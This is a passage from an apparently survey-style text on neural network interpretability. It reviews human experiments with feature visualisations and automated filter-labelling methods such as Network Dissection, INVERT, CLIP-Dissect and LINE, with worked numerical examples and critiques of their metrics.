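Guessing is right half the time, so the percentages look better than they are. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest. The accuracy is then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*p* − 1.

This is a crude model, since people are often partly sure, but it puts the figures on a more useful scale.

| Experiment | References | Accuracy | Share known, if the rest are guesses |
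|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, two photographs | photographs | 92% | 84% |
| | feature visualisations | 82% | 64% |
| | one photograph | 73% | 46% |
| | one feature visualisation | 65% | 30% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, two occlusions | feature visualisations | 68% | 36% |
| | none | 60% | 20% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, two photographs | photographs | about 80% | about 60% |

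A participant can also make the right choice for the wrong reason. Somebody who believes that the invented fur filter detects dogs will still correctly pick a terrier over a red car. A choice between a sheepskin rug and a smooth-haired dog would expose the mistake, but such a pair is unlikely to turn up when one image comes from each extreme. A high score on extreme pairs therefore shows that people can tell strong responses from weak ones, but not that they could correctly say what the filter detects.

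Participants in these experiments did not have to describe the pattern in words, and they could sometimes succeed just by matching colours or textures. The tasks also do not show whether the network uses the unit.

### Replacing the human raters

Experiments with people are too expensive to run on whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could build a program to estimate how well people would understand a unit. They tried two simple predictors, but neither worked. Units with one clear peak in their activation map were no easier to interpret, and nor were units that respond to few images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel continued this work in 2024 with *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

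In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent from photographs that strongly activate a unit and measured how far the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to predict, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across 84 GoogLeNet units. This is a weak relation, accounting for only about 13% of the variation in ranks, and it weakened further when they included all 512 steps. A second measure of how straight the path was showed no relation. They call the evidence preliminary.

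Barez and colleagues describe a broader effort to replace human analysis with automated pipelines, based on the assumption that manual work is the bottleneck. But an automated score is useful only if it matches human judgement, and it may not. Borowski and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Biessmann and Refiano in which automated measures of explanation quality didn't match people's rankings.

### Do synthetic images take the same path through the network?

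People may learn less from feature visualisations because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this difference using units in GoogLeNet's last layer, where it is known what each unit responds to, such as cats. If a visualisation of the cat unit shows the features the network uses to detect cats, it should activate roughly the same filters in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

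They measured the similarity of two images in each layer with Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the activations. Two photographs of the same class gave an upper baseline *s*, and two photographs of different classes gave a lower one *d*. If *v* is the similarity between a visualisation and photographs of its class, the normalised similarity is

(*v* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*).

A value of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another. A value of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do. For example, if *s* = 0.50, *d* = 0.30 and *v* = 0.35, the result is 0.25.

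For ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualisations each, the normalised similarity stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, a cat photograph's activations were no closer to a cat visualisation's than to a pizza photograph's. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as colour, but argue it should match them in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

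A reviewer suggested that any image unlike the training data might fail this test. Geirhos and colleagues computed new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one with new pictures of ImageNet's classes and one with only objects outside those classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. The result therefore can't be explained just by the degree to which these new photographs differ from the training data, though visualisations may differ from it much more than any photograph does.

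Another possible explanation is layout. The largest layer contributed 802,816 values to each comparison, so the test apparently compares every position in every activation map instead of one number per filter. A visualisation that repeats a cat's eye across the picture could then get a low score even if it strongly activates an eye filter. Photographs vary in layout too, but many have a subject near the middle with background around it. Repeating the test with only each filter's maximum or mean would help to settle this.

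The result also covers only one network, one visualisation method and units in the last layer, and Geirhos and colleagues say other networks might behave differently. Passing the test wouldn't prove a visualisation right either, because a realistic picture of a cow on grass could pass even if the unit responds only to the grass.

### What no visualisation can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies to any method based on maximising activation. They treat a unit as a function *f* that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation gives the viewer the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activation values. The viewer must then predict *f*(*x*) for a new image *x*.

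A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any strategy and any visualisation, there is a unit with that visualisation for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

The proof needs only very simple functions. In the example below, the "image" is a single number *x*:

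```
x               0     0.25   0.5    0.75   1
narrow unit     0     0      0      0.5    1
broad unit      0     0.5    1      1      1
```

Both units have their lowest value at *x* = 0 and their highest at *x* = 1, so they have the same visualisation. (The flat stretches can slope very slightly to avoid ties.) At *x* = 0.5, one unit gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The viewer can't be certain whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

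The theorem covers neural networks in general, ideally trained networks, and functions that only rise or only fall. A guarantee requires knowing much more about the function, for instance that it is a straight line in one variable. The problem also affects photographs, because two units can have the same ten strongest images and still respond differently to images very close to these.

This may seem to contradict the 82% accuracy that people achieved with feature visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a viewer and a unit can be well matched, which makes the viewer's predictions right. Perhaps ImageNet and ordinary training methods tend to produce units that match viewers well. But the researchers know of no way for a viewer to tell in advance whether they match, and the same predictions would be wrong for a different unit with the same visualisation.

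The theorem therefore limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't show how often visualisations mislead people about real networks. The drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile is the more practical warning. It fits the example above, since someone who sees only the extremes can't tell a narrow unit from a broad one. Someone with access to a network can also deliberately alter it so that its visualisations mislead people while its answers barely change.

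### Which images to rely on

Top-activating photographs are the best starting point. In these experiments they were at least as helpful as visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method, and they take less computing. It helps to look at about nine, next to the photographs that activate the filter least, because seeing more photographs and seeing the least-activating ones both tended to improve people's predictions. A description based on these photographs may not fit the filter's weaker responses.

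The obvious way to check this is to look at images sampled from across the range. None of the four experiments gave participants such images as references, so it is unclear how much they improve predictions.

As Geirhos and colleagues recommend, feature visualisations are best used to explore what a filter might detect, not to confirm it, and always together with images from the dataset. In the occlusion experiment, using visualisations as well as photographs didn't improve accuracy, so agreement between the two is only weak extra support. Disagreement is more useful. If the photographs show dogs on grass and the visualisation shows only grass, the next step is to find photographs of grass without dogs.

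MACO images are a better choice than the older Fourier images for class scores in newer networks. For hidden filters, they need the same caution as other visualisations until someone tests them against photographs. None of these experiments included neuron features or images from prompt optimisation, so the same caution applies to them.

An engineer can check their interpretation of the images by running a small version of these experiments. They first write down what the filter seems to detect, then draw 40 pairs of unseen photographs, each with one photograph near the 90th percentile of the filter's activation and one near the median. For each pair, they predict which photograph activates the filter more. Someone guessing at random would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time.

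## Matching a filter to a labelled set of concepts

Describing filters by eye is slow, and two people may describe the same images differently. If people have outlined and named the concepts in the probing images, a program can compare those outlines with a filter's active areas and pick the concept whose outlines match best. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard way to do this in *Network Dissection*.

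### How Network Dissection assigns a label

The probing dataset, Broden, combines five earlier collections into about 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most labels have a mask marking the pixels that show the concept, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

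The procedure for each filter has six steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the frozen network and save the filter's activation maps.
2. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of all values in these maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks by interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These form the filter's mask.
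5. Compute the IoU between the filter's mask and each concept's mask, adding up the pixels over the whole dataset before dividing.
6. Label the filter with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a filter's mask has 400 pixels, a concept's mask has 900 and they share 150. Together they cover 400 + 900 − 150 = 1,150 pixels, so the IoU is 150/1,150 = 0.13 and the filter counts as a detector. If they shared only 50 pixels, the IoU would be 50/1,250 = 0.04, which is right at the cut-off, even though 350 of the filter's 400 pixels would lie outside the concept.

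An IoU of 0.04 is low but still well above chance. A mask that covered a random 0.5% of all pixels would also cover about 0.5% of any concept's pixels, so its IoU would stay below about 0.005. What 0.04 means, however, depends on how common the concept is, because the filter's mask always covers about 0.5% of the pixels:

| Concept's share of all pixels | Highest possible IoU | Share of the filter's active area on the concept when the IoU is 0.04 |
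|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot reach 0.04 |

A filter can therefore pass for a rare concept while mostly responding to other things, and fail for a very common one while responding to nothing else. (The figures are approximate, because the totals leave out images that have no labels of the concept's kind.)

### Whether people accept the labels

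Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the 15 images that most activated each filter in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, with the active patches highlighted. The workers judged whether a label described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

These percentages cover only the filters that people had already described. In the last layer, that was 194 of 256 filters, so the accepted labels cover about 54% of the layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the results down by type of concept. In the last layer, workers accepted 86% of scene labels and 75% of object labels, but only 39% of texture labels. The workers' verdicts apply only to each filter's strongest responses.

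### What the first results showed

Bau and colleagues compared layers and networks by counting unique detectors, the number of concepts for which a layer has at least one detector. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more objects and parts appeared in the last convolutional layer. This matches the usual account of how features build up with depth.

ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet-161 (which Zhou and colleagues added), VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But the count favours wide layers, and ResNet-152 has 2,048 filters in that layer, compared with AlexNet's 256. VGG-16 had the most unique detectors per filter. The ranking also doesn't match the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found no network easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

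The training task had a large effect on which detectors a network contained. Networks trained to classify scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet's object classes, perhaps because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors.

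A filter's label can also change when training continues. Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes and found that 139 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One of the others changed from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls.

### Whether single filters are special

Labelling filters one by one makes sense only if single filters match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of filters do. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations looked just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. At each position they multiplied the vector *a* of 256 activations by a random rotation matrix *Q*:

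*r* = *Qa*.

Each value in *r* is a weighted sum of all 256 filters. For example, if one filter responds to dogs and another to grass, rotating just those two by 45 degrees gives (dog + grass)/√2, which responds equally to both. Multiplying *r* by the transpose of *Q* recovers *a* exactly, so a network that includes this step gives the same outputs as before.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and smaller rotations gave smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the layers that follow the rotation, without supplying the inverse rotation. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation.

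The procedure therefore wouldn't produce these labels for just any direction. Training tends to align concepts with single filters, at least in these networks, even though classification doesn't require it. But the experiment compares filters only with random combinations of them, and a combination trained to match a concept may well fit it better than any single filter.

### Labels made of several concepts

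A single word is often too narrow. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allow a label to be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. With invented figures for a filter whose mask has 400 pixels, the calculation looks like this:

| Formula | Pixels in the formula's mask | Shared with the filter | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 900 | 150 | 0.13 |
| water OR river | 1,400 | 250 | 0.16 |
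| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 900 | 240 | 0.23 |

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The search starts from the best single concepts, extends each formula with every available concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One filter had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that added pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, but excluded football fields, raised this to 0.17. The filter seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

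Longer formulas almost always fit at least as well as shorter ones, because the search can keep the short formula. A higher IoU is therefore weak evidence that the extra terms mean anything. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. The distinction takes judgement. For example, they counted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as meaningful because all three contain vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

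Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds it. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161, and in most of these cases the concepts differed. The optimal formulas raised the mean IoU for the affected ResNet units only from 0.073 to 0.077, so quite different descriptions can fit a filter almost equally well.

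Formulas can also suggest behaviour that nobody has observed. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such pictures. The optimal search applied the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

### Labels for weaker activations

A threshold at the top 0.5% leaves out moderate responses, just as a grid of top-activating images does. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sort a filter's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and search for a three-concept formula in each. Their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18 show how misleading IoU can be:

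| Activation range | Mean IoU | Units with an unspecialised label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

An unspecialised label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", covers part of almost every image. La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and got unspecialised labels in every range, so the search returns such labels when the activations are random. Yet the lowest range has the highest IoU, even though nearly all its labels are unspecialised. Running the search on an untrained copy of a network is an easy way to learn which labels to ignore.

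In the higher ranges, some units become more specific as activation increases. One responded to streets throughout, but in progressively narrower settings. Another unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic across all five ranges, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the highest activations alone. Both figures are subjective, but the difference suggests that a label based on a unit's highest activations often doesn't fit its lower ones.

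### Labels without masks

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, and comparing masks requires a filter with an activation map. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that requires only labels for whether each image contains the concept. It usually averages a filter's map into one number, then scores each concept by AUC, the chance that an image with the concept activates the filter more than an image without it.

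For example, suppose three images with the concept give activations of 9, 7 and 4, and four images without it give 8, 3, 2 and 1. The image with the concept has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give about 0.5. INVERT can also use beam search to combine concepts into formulas.

Narrow labels tend to get the highest AUC, so the user has to decide how much AUC to give up for a broader label. For one ResNet-18 filter, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover at least 1%, INVERT returned a broader one built from "public transport" and "motor vehicle", with an AUC of 0.82.

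Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units, whose correct labels are known. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named the right class for 73% to 87% of the units, and Network Dissection did so for about 19% to 20%. That comparison favours INVERT, because Network Dissection compares a unit's map with a mask, and a classifier's output unit gives only one number per image. On two segmentation networks, whose output units do produce maps, INVERT scored 98.8% and 95.2%, and Network Dissection scored 95.1% and 95.2%.

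Even a filter with an AUC of 0.96 can produce many false alarms when the concept is rare, as happened with the Monarch butterfly unit. A filter with that score might exceed a threshold on 90% of the images that contain the concept and 10% of those that don't. If 150 out of 50,000 images contain the concept, that gives 135 hits and 4,985 false alarms, so about 97% of the images above the threshold don't contain it.

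INVERT also reports a p-value from the Mann–Whitney test, which measures whether the two groups of images differ in activation by more than chance would explain. A low p-value is easy to get with this many images. For an ImageNet class with 50 images out of 50,000, an AUC of about 0.58 is significant at the usual 5% level, and about 25 out of 1,000 unrelated classes would reach that by chance, so the test can rule out a poor label but can't confirm a good one.

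Sen Sarma and colleagues used concept induction for their scene classifier. This method searches an ontology instead of a flat list. An ontology is a formal hierarchy of classes in which, for example, a bus is a kind of vehicle. The program receives one group of images that strongly activate a unit and another group that do not, and looks for a class that covers the contents of the first group but not the second. If the first group shows buses, vans and lorries, it can choose the broader class "vehicle". Sen Sarma and colleagues ran their statistical test on new images. This is a better check than computing a p-value from the images that suggested the label, because a chance match is unlikely to recur in new images.

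### Whether any of these filters are object detectors

Gale and colleagues, who studied the Monarch unit, argue that convolutional classifiers have no object detectors in their hidden layers. They compared several measures of selectivity, which gave very different pictures of AlexNet:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the 60 most activating images that come from one class | above 0.9 for 14 of 2,239 units in the second fully connected layer |
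| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity | (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the mean activation for the class and *n* the mean for all other images | above 0.9 for 1,487 of the same units |
| Recall at perfect precision | share of the class's images that activate the unit more than every image from other classes | at most 0.08 |
| Maximum informedness | hit rate minus false-alarm rate at the best threshold | at most 0.91 |

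The measure based on means is the easiest to score highly on. A unit that responds to only one image, of a school bus, scores a perfect 1 even if it misses all other school buses. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

Gale and colleagues also showed people panels of 100 images, each panel synthesised for a single unit, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59.3% of the output units, but for only 4.3% of the filters in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% of the units in the first fully connected layer.

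They then measured how units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" responded to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The best VGG-16 unit had an IoU of 0.15. Its mean activation was 158 for buses and 15 for other images, but only 53 of its 100 most activating images showed buses. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the bus unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, had no buses in its top 100.

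Some of these criticisms of Network Dissection have good answers. The Monarch unit had many false alarms mostly because Monarchs were rare. Its informedness of 0.82 means that, at the best threshold, it responded to at least 82% of Monarchs and at most 18% of other images. The viewers judged synthesised images, which are less informative than photographs, and were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Many filters in a convolutional layer may respond to exactly those features.

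The bus test also measures something different from IoU. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if it contains a bus. IoU measures whether the active area falls on the bus. And 53 buses in the top 100 is about 177 times what chance would give. But "bus" is still a poor description of the GoogLeNet unit if its strongest responses include no buses, whatever its IoU on Broden.

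Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. Their evidence rules out a hidden unit that responds to all buses and nothing else, but not one that responds to buses much more than to most other things. An IoU above 0.04 isn't enough to show even this weaker selectivity without also looking at the images.

### What the concept list leaves out

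Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. The greater danger is that a filter gets a plausible substitute label, as when Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet filter "chequered" where people saw windows.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for a fixed list of concepts. The user types in any concepts, and a segmentation model, which outlines things in images, draws the masks. (Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model in 2020, but it could outline only the concepts it was trained on.) For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the automatic masks gave about the same IoU as human-made masks (0.079 and 0.070, respectively, in the highest activation range).

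The labels agreed less well, with the two kinds of mask sharing only 56% of them in that range. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others came from errors by the segmentation model, which often mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines.

Probing images from the wrong domain cause worse errors. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with masks drawn by people, to label the filters of a network that classifies bird species. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, eight times the usual cut-off, although the network had never been trained to recognise furniture. In a study, 100 participants gave the ADE20K labels an average relevance rating of 1.51 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for labels produced with bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts.

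The probing images should therefore resemble the network's training images, and the list should include textures, shapes and parts as well as objects. It also helps to compare the winning label with the filter's top images and add any concepts that seem to be missing. One filter in the scene network had a label made up of "trade name" and its synonyms, with an IoU of 0.093, but its images showed shops and shop windows, which ADE20K does not label. When La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts and ran the search again, the new label included them and the IoU rose. Adding a wrong concept does little harm, because the search keeps a new concept only if it fits the filter better than the existing ones.

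## Naming a filter in free text with language and image models

Network Dissection and INVERT need labelled images and a list of concepts. Since 2022, researchers have removed these requirements one at a time by using models trained on both images and text. Such models can write a caption for an image, score how well a caption fits an image, or generate an image from a caption.

### Learning from human descriptions

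Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a program called MILAN to describe filters as people do (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022). For about 20,000 units from seven networks, they found the 15 images that activated each unit most and highlighted the active regions. Three crowd workers per unit wrote down what the regions had in common, which gave 60,000 descriptions.

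Two models learn from these descriptions. A captioner estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would give the description *d* to a set of regions *E*. A language model estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use *d* for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest score:

score(*d*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*), with *λ* = 0.2.

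The second term favours descriptions that are rare in general. One of the units in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. With invented probabilities, two descriptions of it might compare like this:

| Description | Probability for these regions | Probability for any unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.70 |
| grass near animals | 0.08 | 0.001 | −1.14 |

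The captioner alone would choose "animals", while MILAN chooses the more specific description.

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks left out of its training. They compared its descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four classifiers, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the captioner alone and 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Hernandez and colleagues call this a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. Some of its descriptions were wrong, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Others were vague, such as "similar color patterns", or described the background instead of the highlighted region.

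*DeViL* (2023) trained a newer captioner on the same descriptions, but raised the average BERTScore only from 0.362 to 0.382. The training data are a more serious limit than the captioner. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy* that MILAN depends on one annotated dataset and is less useful for tasks outside it. A network that reads X-rays would probably need a new set of human descriptions.

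### Matching activations to words with CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) doesn't need human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a pair of models trained on images and their captions. One model turns images into vectors and the other turns text into vectors, and an image and a text that belong together get similar vectors. The method has three steps.

1. Compute CLIP's similarity between every probing image and every candidate word.
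2. Run the same images through the network under study and average the filter's activation map into one number per image.
3. Choose the word whose similarities best match the filter's activations.

The probing images need no labels, and the words can come from anywhere. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. They found that the way of matching in step 3 has a large effect. Plain cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the filter. Their best formula was

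score(*t*) = Σ log[1 + *b*(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)] − *λ* log *p*(*t*),

where the sum runs over all images *x*. Here *b*(*x*) is the probability that *x* belongs among the filter's strongly activating images, and *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability, derived from CLIP, that the word *t* describes *x*. An image with *b* = 0 adds log 1 = 0, so it has no influence. An image with *b* = 1 adds log *p*(*t* | *x*), and one with *b* = 0.5 and *p*(*t* | *x*) = 0.2 adds log 0.6. As in MILAN, the last term penalises words that fit almost anything.

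For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect named exactly the right scene for 58% of 267 output units, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Both used Broden's images and concept list, but only Network Dissection used its annotations. Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units to be a good match. CLIP-Dissect took four minutes to label every filter in five layers of a ResNet-50.

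However, CLIP-Dissect can only return words on its list. Oikarinen and Weng used it to label the output units of an ImageNet classifier, then measured how close each label was in meaning to the correct class name, with 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.97 with ImageNet's class names. Missing words therefore seem to explain much of the error.

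### Writing and testing new labels

Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no word list or training. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, it uses a captioning model to describe crops from the filter's top images, and a language model to condense the captions into candidate labels. An image model then generates pictures of each candidate, and the method ranks the candidates by how strongly their pictures activate the filter. These steps run only once, so the later ones are unlikely to recover a pattern that the captions miss. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame the crops for over-broad labels such as "various perched creatures".

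MAIA, by Shaham and colleagues (2024), lets a multimodal language model run its own experiments. The model has tools to find the images that most activate a filter, generate new images and edit existing ones, so it can test a possible label before giving its answer. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that such systems are complex and hard to follow. Neither of the 2026 comparisons below includes MAIA, so they can't show whether its experiments lead to better labels.

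### LINE: a loop with a scoreboard

Zaigrajew and colleagues' own method, *LINE*, also tests its guesses but follows a fixed procedure. It works through one filter at a time.

1. Start a scoreboard with ten ImageNet class names, of which five are the classes whose photographs activate the filter most and five are random.
2. Have a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) read the scoreboard and propose a new concept of one to three words.
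3. Have an image generator (Stable Diffusion XL) draw five pictures of the concept from different angles and in different lighting.
4. Run the pictures through the network and record the filter's mean activation as the concept's score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then have the language model sum up the top three concepts in one phrase and score that too.

The highest-scoring concept becomes the label. The table uses filter 1255 in the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes as an example and leaves out the weaker starting concepts.

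| Round | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| Start | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 1 | parallel bars (again) | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 to 7 | bar, weighted axis, iron, heavy bar | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| 8 and 9 | dumbbell and barbell (again) | 0.72 and 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
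| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" isn't an ImageNet class, so a search limited to the starting list would have ended with "pool table". Three of the ten rounds repeated concepts that already had a score, apparently because the prompt only forbids repeating the language model's own earlier proposals. From round 3 on, every proposal before the summary concerned weights and bars. None followed up on the pool table, although it had scored higher than the dumbbell. The filter may respond to two different things, or to something that gyms and games rooms share. The label "weightlifting" doesn't show which, and "table-based exercise" scored lower than "pool table".

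Across all the networks tested, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of filters on average. The rest kept a label from the starting vocabulary.

### What LINE's scores mean

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four methods on 100 filters from the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Method | AUC | Correlation as printed | Correlation after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
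| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The AUC comes from the CoSy benchmark, which compares the filter's activations on generated pictures of the label with its activations on ordinary photographs. The correlation uses only real photographs, and relates the filter's activation on each one to a score for how well the label fits it. The score comes from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

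LINE's correlation appears to be about 0.08, although the table prints it as 0.81. The caption gives the column a scaling factor of 10⁻¹, and another table in the paper with the same factor includes a value of 1.11, which is impossible for an unscaled correlation. A correlation of 0.08 explains less than 1% of the variation in the filter's activations (0.08² ≈ 0.006).

A picture of what LINE's label describes almost always activates the filter more than a random photograph does. But how well the label fits a photograph barely helps predict how strongly that photograph activates the filter.

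LINE's lead in AUC is also partly due to the set-up. LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the filter, and the benchmark uses the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell to 0.95, still the highest of the four. LINE also started with the names of the network's training classes, while CLIP-Dissect was limited to common English words.

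Taking the best concept from LINE's starting scoreboard gives an AUC of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.077. LINE's ten rounds and summary raise these to 0.97 and 0.081, so the loop finds concepts that activate the filter more but hardly improves the fit to real photographs. Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations than LINE on the two ResNets trained on scenes (about 0.06 on both, against 0.05 and 0.04).

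### Adding similar images that leave the filter inactive

If a filter detects cartons and many of the cartons in its top images have cats in them, a captioner may well label the filter "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) adds contrastive images. For each of the 30 top images, the method finds the photograph that CLIP rates as most similar among those that activate the filter less than average. For the carton filter, these would tend to be photographs of cats without cartons.

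The contrastive images help first in proposing labels. Bouanani and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. They showed it a grid of nine top images and a grid of nine contrastive ones, and asked for three concepts present in the first grid but absent from the second. For 200 units, the model produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when it saw only the top images. The labels also correlated better with the units' activations for all but one of the models they tried. The largest gain, over 18%, was for one of the two largest models.

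The second use is in choosing among the candidates. Let *u* be CLIP's vector for a top image and *v* its vector for the matching contrastive image, both of length 1. The method removes from *u* some or all of the part that points in the direction of *v*:

*u*′ = *u* − *γ*(*u* · *v*)*v*.

It adds up these adjusted vectors over all pairs, weighting each by the filter's activation on the top image, and picks the label whose text vector best matches the sum. The setting *γ* runs from 0 (no removal) to 1 (complete removal).

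Suppose CLIP's vectors had only two numbers, one for "spider" and one for "web". The top image would be (0.8, 0.6), and the contrastive image, a spider without a web, would be (1, 0).

| *γ* | Adjusted vector | Score for "spider" | Score for "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |

For one unit in the paper, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while the new method chose "spider web". One of the unit's top images shows a web with no spider. For a ResNet-50 filter, the older method SemanticLens, which averages the vectors of the top images, chose "resort area". The new method chose "thatch palm", a tree common at resorts.

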